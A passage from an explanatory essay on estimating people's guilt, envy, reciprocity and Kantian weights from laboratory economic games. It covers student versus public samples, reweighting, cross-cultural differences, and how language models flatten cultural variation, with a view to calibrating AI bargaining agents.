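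Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, instead gave a language model profiles such as altruism 2 out of 5 and risk aversion 4 out of 5, had it play economic games, and looked for the profile that produced the choices closest to each person's. For 1,734 people who had played at least five different roles, the best-matching profiles fell into fewer than a dozen clusters. Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were enough to match behaviour closely across the ten roles they studied, without separate scores for altruism or fairness. However, Jackson and colleagues warn that a good match doesn't show that people have those motives, and a language model told to be trusting may also act more kindly.

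### How far the assumptions move the weights

The standard errors on the Tilburg averages are small, between 0.01 and 0.03 for the three weights, but they are calculated on the assumption that the formula is correct. Van Leeuwen and Alger also estimated the average participant's weights from the same choices under other assumptions. The last column gives a score for how well each version fits, with a penalty for extra parameters, and a lower score is better.

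| Version | α | β | κ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 4,901 |
| Without the Kantian weight | 0.06 | 0.32 | none | 4,969 |
| With reciprocity | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 4,895 |
| True frequencies in place of people's own guesses | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5,399 |
| Logarithm of points in place of points | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 4,733 |

The version with logarithms fits best, and in it the average participant feels no guilt. Logarithms make each extra point worth less than the one before, which is a common way to model risk aversion. A separate lottery task classed 83% of the participants as risk-averse. In one of the ultimatum games, a proposer can offer an even split and keep 50 points for certain, or offer 15 and end with 85 if the other player accepts and 10 if he doesn't. A cautious proposer offers the even split even if she doesn't care about fairness, so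 her choice counts as evidence of guilt if the formula doesn't account for caution.

Using logarithms also matters for the second player in a trust game, who faces no risk. On a logarithmic scale, going from 90 points to 70 is a small loss, while the gap between 90 and 10 remains large. The minimum β at which he returns the money in the 90/70/10 game therefore drops from 0.25 to 0.11.

The finding that most participants slightly liked being ahead comes from a 2021 draft by van Leeuwen and Alger, which allowed for risk aversion from the start and described one of its two types as spiteful. The later version uses the same experiment but assumes in its main estimates that people are indifferent to risk. In those estimates, most participants dislike being ahead, and the corresponding type is indifferent to being ahead. A designer who took a β from this work would build in either guilt or mild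 spite, depending on how the estimates treated risk.

The results on reciprocity are odd too. For the smaller of the two types, the estimate of γ, the extra guilt after a nice first move, was −0.27, meaning that these participants minded being ahead less when the other player had been nice to them. Their extra envy after misbehaviour was also negative, at −0.16. Van Leeuwen and Alger call these results counter-intuitive and note that they partly disappear when the model allows for risk aversion. They add that Bruhin and colleagues found the expected signs, but Charness and Rabin found similarly odd ones.

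### Motives that look alike

Van Leeuwen and Alger needed situations in which Kantian morality and concern about the outcome predict different choices, so that they could tell the two apart. For example, a first player in a trust game might get 30 points by keeping her money, and be sure that the other player will keep everything if she hands it over. If T = 90 and S = 10, she expects 10 points from handing it over whether R is 50 or 70, since she will never receive R. A player who cares only about what will actually happen must therefore make the same choice in both games. But R does matter to a Kantian who would return the money herself. If she has no envy, she hands her money over at R = 70 once her κ reaches 0.2, but at R = 50 only once it reaches one third.

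In the experiment, the share of people handing money over rose with R, from 18% at R = 50 to 46% at R = 70. But their average guess about how many others would return it also rose, from 19% to 31%. Without those guesses, nobody could separate the effect of morality on the increase from the effect of optimism about others.

Even with the guesses, κ can't be identified for a player who believes that the other will do whatever she does. She expects to earn exactly what she would earn if both followed her plan, and κ only shifts weight between these two equal amounts, so its value makes no difference. A selfish player with this belief acts like a complete Kantian. Van Leeuwen and Alger rightly distinguish such a belief from morality in theory, but in practice a participant who cooperates and guesses that most others will too has not revealed what she would have guessed if she had planned to defect.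 Researchers who assume that her guess would have stayed the same will attribute her cooperation to morality or guilt. The test on simulated players could not expose this problem, because van Leeuwen and Alger drew those players' beliefs at random, independently of their preferences.

A selfish second player in the trust game can only err by returning the money, so confusion can look like kindness. Someone who misunderstood the game and chose at random would return the money half the time, compared with 33% for the real participants across the six games. The noise parameter should account for such errors, but it can do so only if the games also include situations in which a mistake would look selfish or make no sense.

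Van Leeuwen and Alger required everyone to pass a quiz before starting, and some of the choices suggest that participants understood the games. In one prisoner's dilemma, only 1% of second players cooperated after a defection, which meant giving up 20 points and tripling the defector's payoff. But 4% of responders rejected an offer of 40 points out of 100 and received 10 instead. If inequity aversion were their only motive, rejecting the offer would require an α of at least 1.5, so some of those rejections were probably mistakes.

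### Estimates from other experiments

The largest collection of such numbers is Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), which combines 289 estimates of the parameters in Fehr and Schmidt's formula from 40 articles. They found a mean envy weight of 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642, and a mean guilt weight of 0.331. A version from a few months earlier used 85 estimates from 26 articles and found similar means of 0.426 and 0.290. They reported that the weights vary widely between studies and between individuals, and depend on the task and on who took part.

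The version without κ is the fair one to compare with Tilburg, since Fehr and Schmidt's formula has no κ. Its guilt estimate is almost the same, at 0.32, but its envy estimate is only 0.06. In the Tilburg ultimatum games, rejecting an offer left both players with 10 points, so under Fehr and Schmidt's formula a responder with an α of 0.467 would refuse 25, 20 or 15 points out of 100. But 90%, 88% and 81% of participants accepted those offers. A mean can be high because a minority is very envious, and an agent that used the mean for every deal would reject terms that most of these people accepted.

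The source of the money may also matter. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, review how people's willingness to share depends on merit and luck. The Tilburg games didn't vary the source, because nobody had earned the points. An AI agent will often bargain with money its owner earned.

The passage of time seems to be a smaller problem than a change of task. Bruhin and colleagues found that they could sort their participants into types unambiguously, and that participants stayed in the same type over time.

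## Correcting for who took part: students, volunteers and the public

Most of the evidence on social preferences comes from volunteers at university laboratories. In *Did we overestimate the role of social preferences?*, Falk, Meier and Zehnder (2010) counted laboratory papers on social preferences in five economics journals from 2004 to 2009 and found that nearly nine in ten used students (89% in the text, 85% in a footnote), though they warn that the figure depends on what counts as a social preference. In *Social Preferences in the Lab*, Cappelen, Nygaard and colleagues (2011) found 24 relevant papers in the top five economics journals from 2000 to 2010. Only four reported experiments with anyone other than students, and eight relied on economics students. Researchers still rely on volunteers. The 453 participants in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024), an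 experiment on social preferences and Kantian morality, came from a list of people in Toulouse who had asked to hear about laboratory experiments.

Students may differ from other adults, and people who volunteer for experiments may differ from those who don't, a problem researchers call **self-selection**. The published weights are too high for the public if volunteers are unusually kind, and too low if students are unusually selfish.

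### One experiment, two groups

Cappelen and colleagues ran the same laboratory experiment with 239 students and with a **representative sample** of 136 Norwegians, meaning one that matched the population on age, sex, employment and income. About half of the students attended a business school in Bergen, and the rest studied subjects such as history, biology and political science in Oslo.

To recruit members of the public, the researchers chose the 27 small statistical districts nearest to the business school, after checking that their residents matched the national population on the four traits. They invited 460 randomly chosen residents by letter, and 30% came. Of the students they invited, 29% came in Bergen and 26% in Oslo.

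Each participant was the dictator in two games, with 500 or 1,000 kroner to divide (1,000 kroner was then about $150). Everyone also played ten trust games, five in each role. Both players started each trust game with some money, 400 kroner in total, and the experimenters multiplied the amount one player passed to the other by one, two or four.

| | Students | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average share given in the dictator game | 27% | 41% |
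| Men who always kept everything | 36% | 5% |
| Women who always kept everything | 18% | 3% |
| Average share sent in the trust game | 54% | 52% |
| Average share returned in the trust game | 21% | 30% |

Students most often gave nothing, while members of the public most often gave half. In the trust game, the public sent no more than the students did but returned 43% more. Because the amount people send depends partly on what they expect to get back, a designer who adjusts student data to represent the public may need to change the agent's preferences but not its expectations about other people.

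Most of the difference in returns came from men. Men from the public returned 36.5%, compared with 19.7% for male students. Women from the public returned 25.9%, compared with 22.5% for female students, a difference that could be due to chance.

### 262 kroner or 413

With 1,000 kroner to divide, the students gave 262 on average and the public gave 413. Suppose a company wants a program to divide 1,000 kroner between its user and a stranger the way people would. The user would keep 738 kroner if the program copied the students' average, and 587 if it copied the public's. Copying the students would therefore make the program less generous than the public, and strangers would receive about 1.5 million kroner less over 10,000 such divisions.

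The two average gifts imply different values of guilt (β). If every dictator gave either half or nothing, as Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts, the students' average of 262 would mean that 52% of players have a β above the threshold of 0.5, and the average of 413 would mean that 83% do. Real gifts vary more, so these percentages are rough. An agent with the median player's β would split the money evenly in both cases, although only just with the students' data, so the agent's behaviour depends on how the data are summarised as well as on who took part.

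The gap of 151 kroner may not come entirely from a difference in preferences. Each dictator divided the money with someone from the same session, and the students and the public had separate sessions. So a student was giving to another student, while a member of the public was giving to someone who might be a pensioner or out of work. The public also received 300 kroner for turning up, to cover their longer journeys, while the students received 100, so some of the public may have felt they could afford to give more.

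The students' field of study matters too. Male economics students gave 19.8%, compared with 26.2% for men in other subjects, while women gave 26.9% and 36.4% respectively. In *From the Field to the Lab* (Frigau, Medda and Pelligra, 2019), the laboratory participants were all economics majors, and they played simple dictator games that a representative sample had already played. The two groups showed a similar overall pattern, but more of the laboratory participants followed their own interest when giving cost them money. In an earlier version of the paper, Frigau and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to what the participants studied. Part of the apparent difference between students and the public may therefore be a difference between economics students and everyone else. In Norway, though, even students of other subjects gave less than the public.

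Some researchers now take the direction of the error for granted. *The Cost of Climate Action* (2024), an experiment on donations to climate activism with 367 American undergraduates, treats its results as a lower bound because students tend to give less in dictator games. The experiment had no other group to compare the students with, so this assumption rests on earlier work.

### A smaller gap in Zurich

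Falk and colleagues avoided some of these problems by mailing the same trust game to 1,000 students at the University of Zurich and 4,000 residents of the city. They told everyone that the other player was an anonymous person living in Zurich. About 300 students and 1,000 residents took part. Each player started with 20 francs. The first player could send the second an even number of francs from 0 to 20, and the experimenters tripled whatever was sent. The second player decided in advance how much to return for each of the 11 possible amounts.

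Students sent 13.47 francs on average and residents sent 13.17, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups also expected similar amounts back. But residents returned more than students at every level:

| Francs sent | Students returned | Residents returned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 3.52 | 2.27 |
| 10 | 16.05 | 18.71 | 2.66 |
| 20 | 31.67 | 35.55 | 3.88 |

Averaged over all 11 amounts, residents returned about 18% more, less than half the gap that Cappelen and colleagues found. One possible reason is that students in Zurich did not know whether they were dealing with another student, but the two studies also differed in payoffs and in how people took part.

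Residents responded to kindness about as strongly as students did, but returned a few francs more whatever the other player had done. For each additional franc sent, students returned another 1.54 francs and residents another 1.60. A designer adjusting student data on this evidence should make the agent somewhat more generous to everyone, without changing how strongly it rewards kind treatment.

The first row of the table is odd, however, because residents returned 3.52 francs on average even when the first player sent nothing. Both players then had 20 francs, so the second player had no lead to feel guilty about. Some residents may have been generous, but others may have misread the form. Here too, any mistake would look like kindness. If residents made more mistakes than students, the true difference in their preferences is smaller than the difference in the table.

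### Whether kinder people volunteer

Researchers rarely know how people who avoid experiments would have behaved. Falk and colleagues were able to compare students who took part with those who didn't by using donation decisions at the University of Zurich. Every semester, each student there had to decide in private whether to donate up to 12 francs to two funds, one for foreign students and one for students in need. The researchers had these decisions for 16,666 students and knew which of them, about 11%, had later taken part in an economics experiment.

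In their first semester, before any laboratory had tried to recruit them, 75% of the future participants gave to at least one fund, as did 75% of the other students. Over all semesters, participants gave on 77% of occasions and other students on 76%. Students who always gave were only about one percentage point more likely to join an experiment than students who never gave.

Ticking a box on an enrolment form is a crude measure of kindness, but an earlier study by Benz and Meier found that students who gave to the funds this way also gave more in a version of the dictator game. The people who joined experiments did differ from the rest in what they studied, with more taking law and medicine and fewer taking arts subjects. Money may do more than kindness to explain who joins, as the title of *Self-Selection into Economics Experiments Is Driven by Monetary Rewards* suggests.

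This evidence makes it unlikely that laboratories attract unusually kind students, but it doesn't cover the public. In the postal experiment, only a quarter of the residents replied, and Falk and colleagues acknowledge that those who replied may differ from those who didn't. Only 37% of the residents who took part were women, although the list of addresses was representative of the city in age, sex and share of foreigners. In the Norwegian study, women made up 61% of the public group.

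### Students and volunteers in Granada

Exadaktylos, Espín and Brañas-Garza (2013), in *Experimental subjects are not different*, studied both problems together, using 765 people from a representative sample of Granada, Spain. An earlier version, *Students, Volunteers and Subjects*, gives the details. Working in pairs, 216 students interviewed participants at home. Participants made five decisions in dictator, ultimatum and trust games, sealed them in an envelope, and had a one in ten chance of being paid. The interviewers then asked participants whether they would come to the university to make similar decisions for real money. The researchers classed the 350 who agreed as volunteers. This gave them volunteers and non-volunteers among both students and other residents.

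Students gave less than other people in the dictator game, by 6% of the sum. Volunteers gave 4% more than non-volunteers, though this difference could be due to chance. The two differences partly cancel out, so student volunteers, the usual participants in laboratory experiments, gave only 1.2% of the sum less than everyone else. Across all five decisions, the clearest difference was in the ultimatum game, where student volunteers offered 3.3% more of the sum than everyone else, and even that result was weak. Exadaktylos and colleagues conclude that student volunteers are suitable participants for studying social preferences.

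That conclusion is too strong for someone who wants to take a number from the data. There were only 90 student volunteers, and real differences can go undetected in small groups. For example, students who did not want to come to the laboratory gave less than other non-volunteers, by 6.8% of the sum, but the statistical test could not rule out chance.

The researchers had also adjusted their comparisons for age, sex, income, education, attitudes to risk, patience, cognitive ability and social ties. This makes sense for testing whether being a student matters in itself. But if older people give more, and the public is older than the students, then the public gives more, and an AI meant to behave like the public should too. A designer needs the unadjusted difference, or has to reverse the adjustments to get from the students to the public.

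Volunteers in Granada were 7.7 percentage points more likely to return money in the trust game than non-volunteers, and the difference came mainly from people who weren't students. The Norwegian public group were also volunteers, who had answered a letter and travelled to a laboratory. If volunteers in Norway are similar to those in Granada, the 30% that this group returned is probably more than people who ignored the letter would have returned. *Religious Pro-Sociality?*, which uses the same Granada survey, notes that interviewing people at home, as in Granada, reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it, because people can still refuse.

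Results from the three cities suggest that students are less generous than the public, but the size of the gap is uncertain. In the dictator game, it was 14 percentage points in the Norwegian study and about 6 in Granada after adjustment. A designer could reasonably treat weights estimated from students as a minimum for the public, but has no good basis for multiplying them by a fixed factor.

### Reweighting and what it can't reach

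The standard way to correct an unbalanced sample is **reweighting**, which counts people from under-represented groups more and people from over-represented groups less. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

The Norwegian students make a simple example. Of the 237 who reported their sex, 127 were men and 110 were women:

| | Share of students | Share of Norwegians | Weight | Average gift |
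|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 53.6% | 49.6% | 0.93 | 22.6% |
| Women | 46.4% | 50.4% | 1.09 | 32.2% |

Weighting by sex raises the average gift from 27.1% to 27.4% (0.496 × 22.6 + 0.504 × 32.2). The public gave 41.2%, so the correction closes less than half a percentage point of the 14-point gap.

Adjusting for subject of study has a larger effect. Few Norwegians are economics students, so weighting by subject would almost remove them from the sample. If we leave economics students out altogether and weight the remaining men and women as before, the average rises to 31.3%. That closes about 30% of the gap, leaving 10 points.

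Weighting by age would not correct a sample of students, because it contains hardly anyone over 50 and no weight can make up for people who aren't there. A few older participants would not help much. If 10 people in a sample of 200 had to represent 40% of the population, each would count eight times. If one of them switched from an even split to giving nothing, the average share given would fall by two percentage points.

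Even a good spread of ages might not have closed the gap. Cappelen and colleagues checked whether age and employment were related to giving among the public, and found no statistically significant link. The members of the public most like students on these two traits are those aged 30 or under without a job. Men in this group gave an estimated 36.7% and women 39.5%, compared with 22.6% and 32.2% for male and female students. The estimates for the public come from small groups, especially the one for men, but they suggest that neither youth nor lack of a job explains why students give less.

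Reweighting works only if the people in each group of the sample resemble the people they stand for. A 22-year-old student may be a poor substitute for a 22-year-old electrician of the same sex. *Students, Volunteers and Subjects* likewise says that researchers can adjust for traits whose distribution they know, but that it is harder to tell whether people still differ for reasons nobody measured. Education, social background and the identity of the other player could all matter. A designer who reports that an AI's preferences were "weighted to the population" should therefore name the traits used for weighting and show that they predict the choices being measured.

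### When the reasons differ too

Cappelen and colleagues found signs that students and the public have different motives, rather than the same motives in different strengths. Raising β until the agent gives as much as the public does may therefore not be enough to correct student data.

The study looked at three possible reasons for returning money in the trust game. One was efficiency, meaning raising the two players' combined payoff. In some games each krone returned became four kroner for the first player, and in others it remained one. Men from the public returned 27.6 percentage points more of their money when each krone became four than when it remained one. The difference was only five to seven points for students, and women from the public showed almost no response.

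Another reason was reciprocity. Women from the public returned about 15 percentage points more to someone who had sent everything than to someone who had sent nothing. The increase was seven or eight points among students, and there was no detectable increase among men from the public.

The last reason was equality. The researchers calculated how much each person would have to return in the trust game to reach the division they had chosen as dictator. For someone who had given away 40% as dictator, this target was the return that left the first player with 40% of the pair's money. When the target rose by 10 percentage points, men from the public returned about 7 points more, male students about 6 and female students about 4. Women from the public returned only about 1 point more, so their choices as dictators were a poor predictor of how much they returned.

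Among the students, men and women had similar motives, which would encourage a designer to use one formula for everyone. The results for the public suggest that some people need a weight on the combined total, while others need a term for reciprocity. Raising β would not add either of these to the agent. However, the public group had only 52 men and 84 women, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They need to be replicated in a larger sample before anyone builds them into a product.

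### Patterns and levels

Student data are more reliable for some purposes than for others. In *Testing the Waters*, Snowberg and Yariv (2021) gave the same survey, with money at stake, to almost all the undergraduates at one university, a representative sample of Americans, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The relationships between different kinds of behaviour were similar in all three groups, and students' behaviour provided bounds on the other groups' behaviour. This supports using student experiments to learn which motives go together or to find a minimum for a weight.

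In an interview with the American Economic Association, Snowberg said that the choice of participants matters to someone who needs the actual value of a discount rate, which measures how much less people value money they have to wait for. The same applies to the weight β in an AI system, because the designer needs its actual value. An economist testing whether anonymity reduces giving can use a sample that gives too little in every condition, but a designer who set β from that sample would carry the error into every deal the agent makes.

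Recruiting the public online is cheaper than inviting people to a laboratory, but the data can be less reliable. Snowberg and Yariv found more random variation in both of their non-student groups than among students. *The Experimenters' Dilemma* (2021) compares a laboratory sample with Mechanical Turk and with Prolific, another website that recruits people for paid studies. About 10% of participants in the laboratory and on Prolific made choices that the study treats as errors, compared with about 37% on Mechanical Turk. Changing the order of the options had no significant effect in the laboratory or on Prolific, but on Mechanical Turk it moved choices by 16 percentage points towards whichever option came first.

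Both online groups also cooperated more than the laboratory group, and they hardly reacted when cooperation became more expensive. This makes β hard to estimate, because the method needs people to react to the cost, as they did in Tilburg. If the share who cooperate stays the same at every cost, people may have preferences too firm for the cost to change their choice, or they may not be paying attention to the payoffs. If inattention is mistaken for firm preferences, the resulting agent will give away too much of its owner's money. The Prolific results are harder to interpret, since participants there made few obvious errors and still barely responded to the cost.

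A more direct approach is to estimate the formula on a broad population from the start, as Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest did for inequity aversion in 2008. They also used people's expectations about others in the estimation. A designer who followed them would still have to deal with people who refuse to take part, but would not have to guess how students differ from pensioners.

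## Checking other societies and life outside the laboratory

Even a perfect sample of one country's adults shows only how people in that country behave in a game. A company that sells a bargaining agent will probably sell it in many countries, and the agent will deal with rents, invoices and used bikes. Before a designer puts a laboratory estimate of β into a product, she needs to know how much it varies between societies and whether people who share points in a game also share things of value elsewhere.

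### Ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies

Until about 2000, nearly all the players in cross-country comparisons were university students. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported results from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Twelve experienced field researchers ran the ultimatum game in these societies, with a day or two's wages at stake. In most places the players did not know whom they were paired with, and the researchers excluded anyone who did not seem to understand the game.

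In industrial societies, proposers offer about 44% on average by the researchers' count. In the small-scale societies, group averages ran from 26% to 58%, the highest being among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. Six of the other groups show how offers and rejections combined:

| Group | Country | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
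| Hadza (small camp) | Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimané | Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Orma | Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Aché | Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 |

No group behaved like *homo economicus*, but the groups departed from it in different ways. Nearly half of the Tsimané offers were 30% of the sum or less, and nobody rejected any of them. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder rejects an offer of 30% only if their envy weight α is above 0.75, and an offer of 20% only if it is above a third. The Tsimané may therefore have little envy, while the Hadza, who rejected many low offers, would need more envy to fit the formula.

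The Au and their neighbours the Gnau are harder to describe with this formula, because they rejected offers above half about as often as low ones. A responder who accepts $6 out of $10 ends up $2 ahead, so accepting is worth 6 − 2β to him and he refuses only if his β is above 3. Refusing $9 still requires a β above 1.1. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is below 1, so their formula can't produce these refusals. Henrich and colleagues explain them by local custom. In these societies, accepting a large gift commits a person to repay it when the giver chooses, and lowers his standing until he does. A designer who estimated β from these refusals would be treating a worry about debt as guilt about being ahead.

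Average offers were higher in groups whose members relied more on markets or gained more by working together. These two economic features together explained 68% of the variation between groups, while sex, age and relative wealth did not predict what people offered. But the researchers themselves ranked the groups on the two features, and with so few groups the pattern may look stronger than it is.

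Henrich and colleagues think players asked themselves which familiar situation the game resembled. Some Orma played a **public goods game**, in which players put money into a shared pot that the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. They quickly named it after *harambee*, the Kenyan custom of village collections for schools and roads, and contributed 58% of their money. The Machiguenga, who rarely cooperate outside the family, contributed 22%.

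One of the experimenters argued in Evonomics, an online magazine, that these games measure norms for brief cash dealings with strangers. He says people who make low offers are favouring their family and local network over someone they don't know. If he is right, the low weight a person puts on a stranger's payoff would be a poor guide to how that person treats a cousin.

### Punishing the generous

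Differences between societies also appear among students once players can punish each other. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round. A token put in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it earned the group 1.6 tokens but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. If everyone contributed everything, each player earned 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one contributed.

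The groups played ten rounds of this game. They also played ten rounds in which members saw each other's contributions and could pay one token to take three from someone else. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, for six of the cities were:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk (now Dnipro) | 10.6 | 10.9 |
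| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in every city punished people who had contributed less than they had, and the cities differed only slightly in how harshly. They differed much more in **antisocial punishment**, which means punishing someone who has contributed as much as oneself or more. It was lowest in Boston and highest in Muscat, and in some cities students punished generous players as harshly as free riders. Students contributed less when punishment was possible in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

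Revenge is a likely reason that some students punished generous players. In the 16 cities taken together, students who had lost tokens to punishment in one round were more likely to do this in the next. This antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were readier to excuse tax evasion or fare dodging. However, the participants in each city were all students from similar middle-class backgrounds, so the differences may not hold for whole populations.

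These results make it risky to call one society more cooperative than another. Without punishment, the Muscat students contributed twice as much as the Melbourne students, but with punishment they contributed less than the Melbourne students did. The effect of a preference also depends on how others respond to it. An agent that spends its owner's money on punishing free riders might raise contributions in Boston but provoke retaliation in Athens.

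### The WEIRD argument and its critics

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, used evidence of this kind to criticise much of behavioural science. They coined the term WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and cited a count in which 96% of the participants in leading psychology journals came from such societies, which had 12% of the world's population. Neuroanthropology's *We agree it’s WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010), a blog post on the article, separates the article's claim that researchers study a narrow group of people from its more controversial claim that this group tends to be unusual, including in its sense of fairness and its cooperation.

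Critics mostly accepted the first claim and attacked the second. Bennis and Medin, in *Weirdness is In the Eye of the Beholder* (2010), argue that WEIRD people look peculiar because researchers developed their methods and concepts on them. If economists had built their standard games around the obligations that come with gifts in New Guinea, for example, the Au might have looked ordinary and Bostonians strange.

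Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that people in different societies interpret the same game differently and may not differ deeply in psychology. Henrich and colleagues had written something similar about *harambee*, but concluded that everyday economic life shapes the preferences themselves. Offers and rejections can't show which account is right, because they fit both. A designer can change β from one country to another if preferences differ. If interpretations differ, a national β would not help, and the agent has to recognise whether its customer regards a deal as a sale, a favour or a debt.

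The WEIRD label also has critics. Ghai's *It’s time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy* objects that humanity does not split neatly into two groups. An article from the Association for Psychological Science adds that comparing WEIRD with non-WEIRD samples can mislead if researchers ignore the differences among people within each country.

### Most of the variation lies within countries

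Only a survey that covers many people in many countries can show how large those internal differences are. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) presents the Global Preferences Survey, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries that together hold about 90% of the world's population. The polling company Gallup interviewed a representative sample in each country in 2012, usually about 1,000 people.

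Paid games would have cost too much on this scale, so the researchers used survey questions that had predicted choices in paid experiments in Germany. For altruism, they asked how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros people would donate, adjusting the sum to local incomes, and how willing they were to give to good causes. For positive reciprocity, people chose a thank-you present for a stranger who had helped them when they were lost, and rated their willingness to return favours. For negative reciprocity, they answered questions about taking revenge and punishing unfair behaviour. For trust, they answered one question, about whether others have only the best intentions.

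The scores below are in standard deviations, a measure of how far people typically are from the average, and the world average is set at zero. The last row gives the share of the variation between individuals that comes from differences between countries.

| Region | Altruism | Positive reciprocity | Negative reciprocity | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Canada and Australia | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
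| Western Europe | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.22 | −0.02 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
| South and East Asia | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −0.15 | −0.34 | −0.11 | −0.33 |
| South America | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Share between countries | 12.3% | 12.0% | 7.0% | 8.2% |

Western Europe scores almost the same as South America on altruism and well below the United States, Canada and Australia, which supports Ghai's objection to treating WEIRD countries as one group. About 80% of all pairs of countries differ significantly in altruism, but national differences are small compared with the differences among people in the same country.

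Differences between countries account for 12.3% of the variation in altruism, so country averages typically lie about 0.35 standard deviations from the world average, while individuals typically lie about 0.94 standard deviations from their own country's average. Knowing where a customer lives therefore reduces the typical error in guessing her altruism by only about 6%. If one country's average is 0.35 standard deviations above another's, and scores in both follow a bell curve, a random person from the first country scores higher than a random person from the second about 60% of the time.

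Some of the variation within countries is noise, since people may answer differently if asked again. If only half of the variation in the scores is stable, the share of real differences that lies between countries doubles, to about 25% for altruism. In a pessimistic case that Falk and colleagues also consider, only a third is stable and the share triples to about 37%. They are confident that the true share does not exceed 50%.

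Country, sex, age and self-rated skill at maths together account for about 13% of the variation in altruism, hardly more than country alone. Using states or provinces instead of countries raises this to 19%. A designer who weights a sample by age, sex and nationality therefore leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Countries in the survey that score high on altruism also tend to score high on positive reciprocity (a correlation of 0.71), but negative reciprocity has no clear relationship with either. A designer therefore can't infer how willing people are to punish from how willing they are to give. She also can't read an α or β from these scores, because they rank people by their answers to hypothetical questions. Turning the scores into weights would require people in each country to play paid games as well as answer the questions.

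### Language models make societies look too similar

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) found that the answers of four recent models were a poor substitute for data. This is a problem for a designer who might use a language model's description of how people in Kenya or Peru behave to adjust an agent for each country. In the survey used for comparison, more than 25,000 people, mostly students, in 90 societies rated how acceptable 15 behaviours were in ten situations each. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then estimated the average rating in each society.

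The models' estimates varied between societies by less than half as much as the survey ratings did (ratios of 0.43 to 0.49). The models also had trouble identifying which societies were stricter, and the average correlation between their estimates and the survey ratings across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviours such as talking or reading a newspaper. Asking the models in the local language helped only modestly.

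When Eriksson and colleagues asked four models for ratings without naming a society, three gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. When the ratings were compared with people's actual survey answers, the United States was only the 4th to 24th closest of the 90 societies, depending on the model. The models seem to default to their own estimates for the United States, which are partly wrong.

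Models can also agree more with some groups within a country than with others. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek 47 questions from the European Social Survey, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The models agreed more with richer and better-educated people, and with people from more Western countries. A person's country predicted the level of agreement about as well as 15 social and demographic traits combined, and country and traits together predicted it best.

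An earlier comparison, *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025), used the World Values Survey and older models. GPT-3.5 answered most like people in WEIRD countries, and BLOOM, an open multilingual model, answered least like them. Less WEIRD models were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that other language models judged to conflict with human rights, so making a model less WEIRD does not necessarily improve it.

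All three comparisons rely on opinions and norm ratings, and none of them had models divide money. A model may judge flirting on a bus as an American would and still bargain quite differently. If models also halved the differences in ultimatum offers, group averages that actually range from 26% to 58% would appear to range from about 34% to 50%. An agent that relied on such estimates would overestimate offers from Machiguenga proposers and underestimate offers from the Lamelara.

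### Do people behave better when someone is watching?

The evidence so far comes from people who knew that a researcher would record their answers. Steven Levitt and John List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, argue that this makes them look kinder than they are. In their model, utility has two parts:

utility = value of own payoff + moral value of the action

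The moral part depends on how much the action harms others, the norms that apply, and how closely other people are watching. A laboratory changes all three. Participants know that someone is studying them, they face an unfamiliar task with few alternatives, and the sums are usually small. Levitt and List add that markets may attract different people than experiments do.

In the trust game with payoffs of 90, 70 and 10, the second player gives up 20 points (90 − 70) by returning money. Suppose keeping it all feels as bad to him as losing 25 points if a researcher will see his choice, but only 10 if nobody will. He then returns money in the laboratory and keeps it all elsewhere. Keeping it puts him 80 points ahead of the first player (90 − 10), so his guilt weight β would be 0.31 in the laboratory (25 ÷ 80) and 0.13 elsewhere (10 ÷ 80). An economist who sees only the laboratory choice will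 attribute it to guilt, although it is partly a response to being watched.

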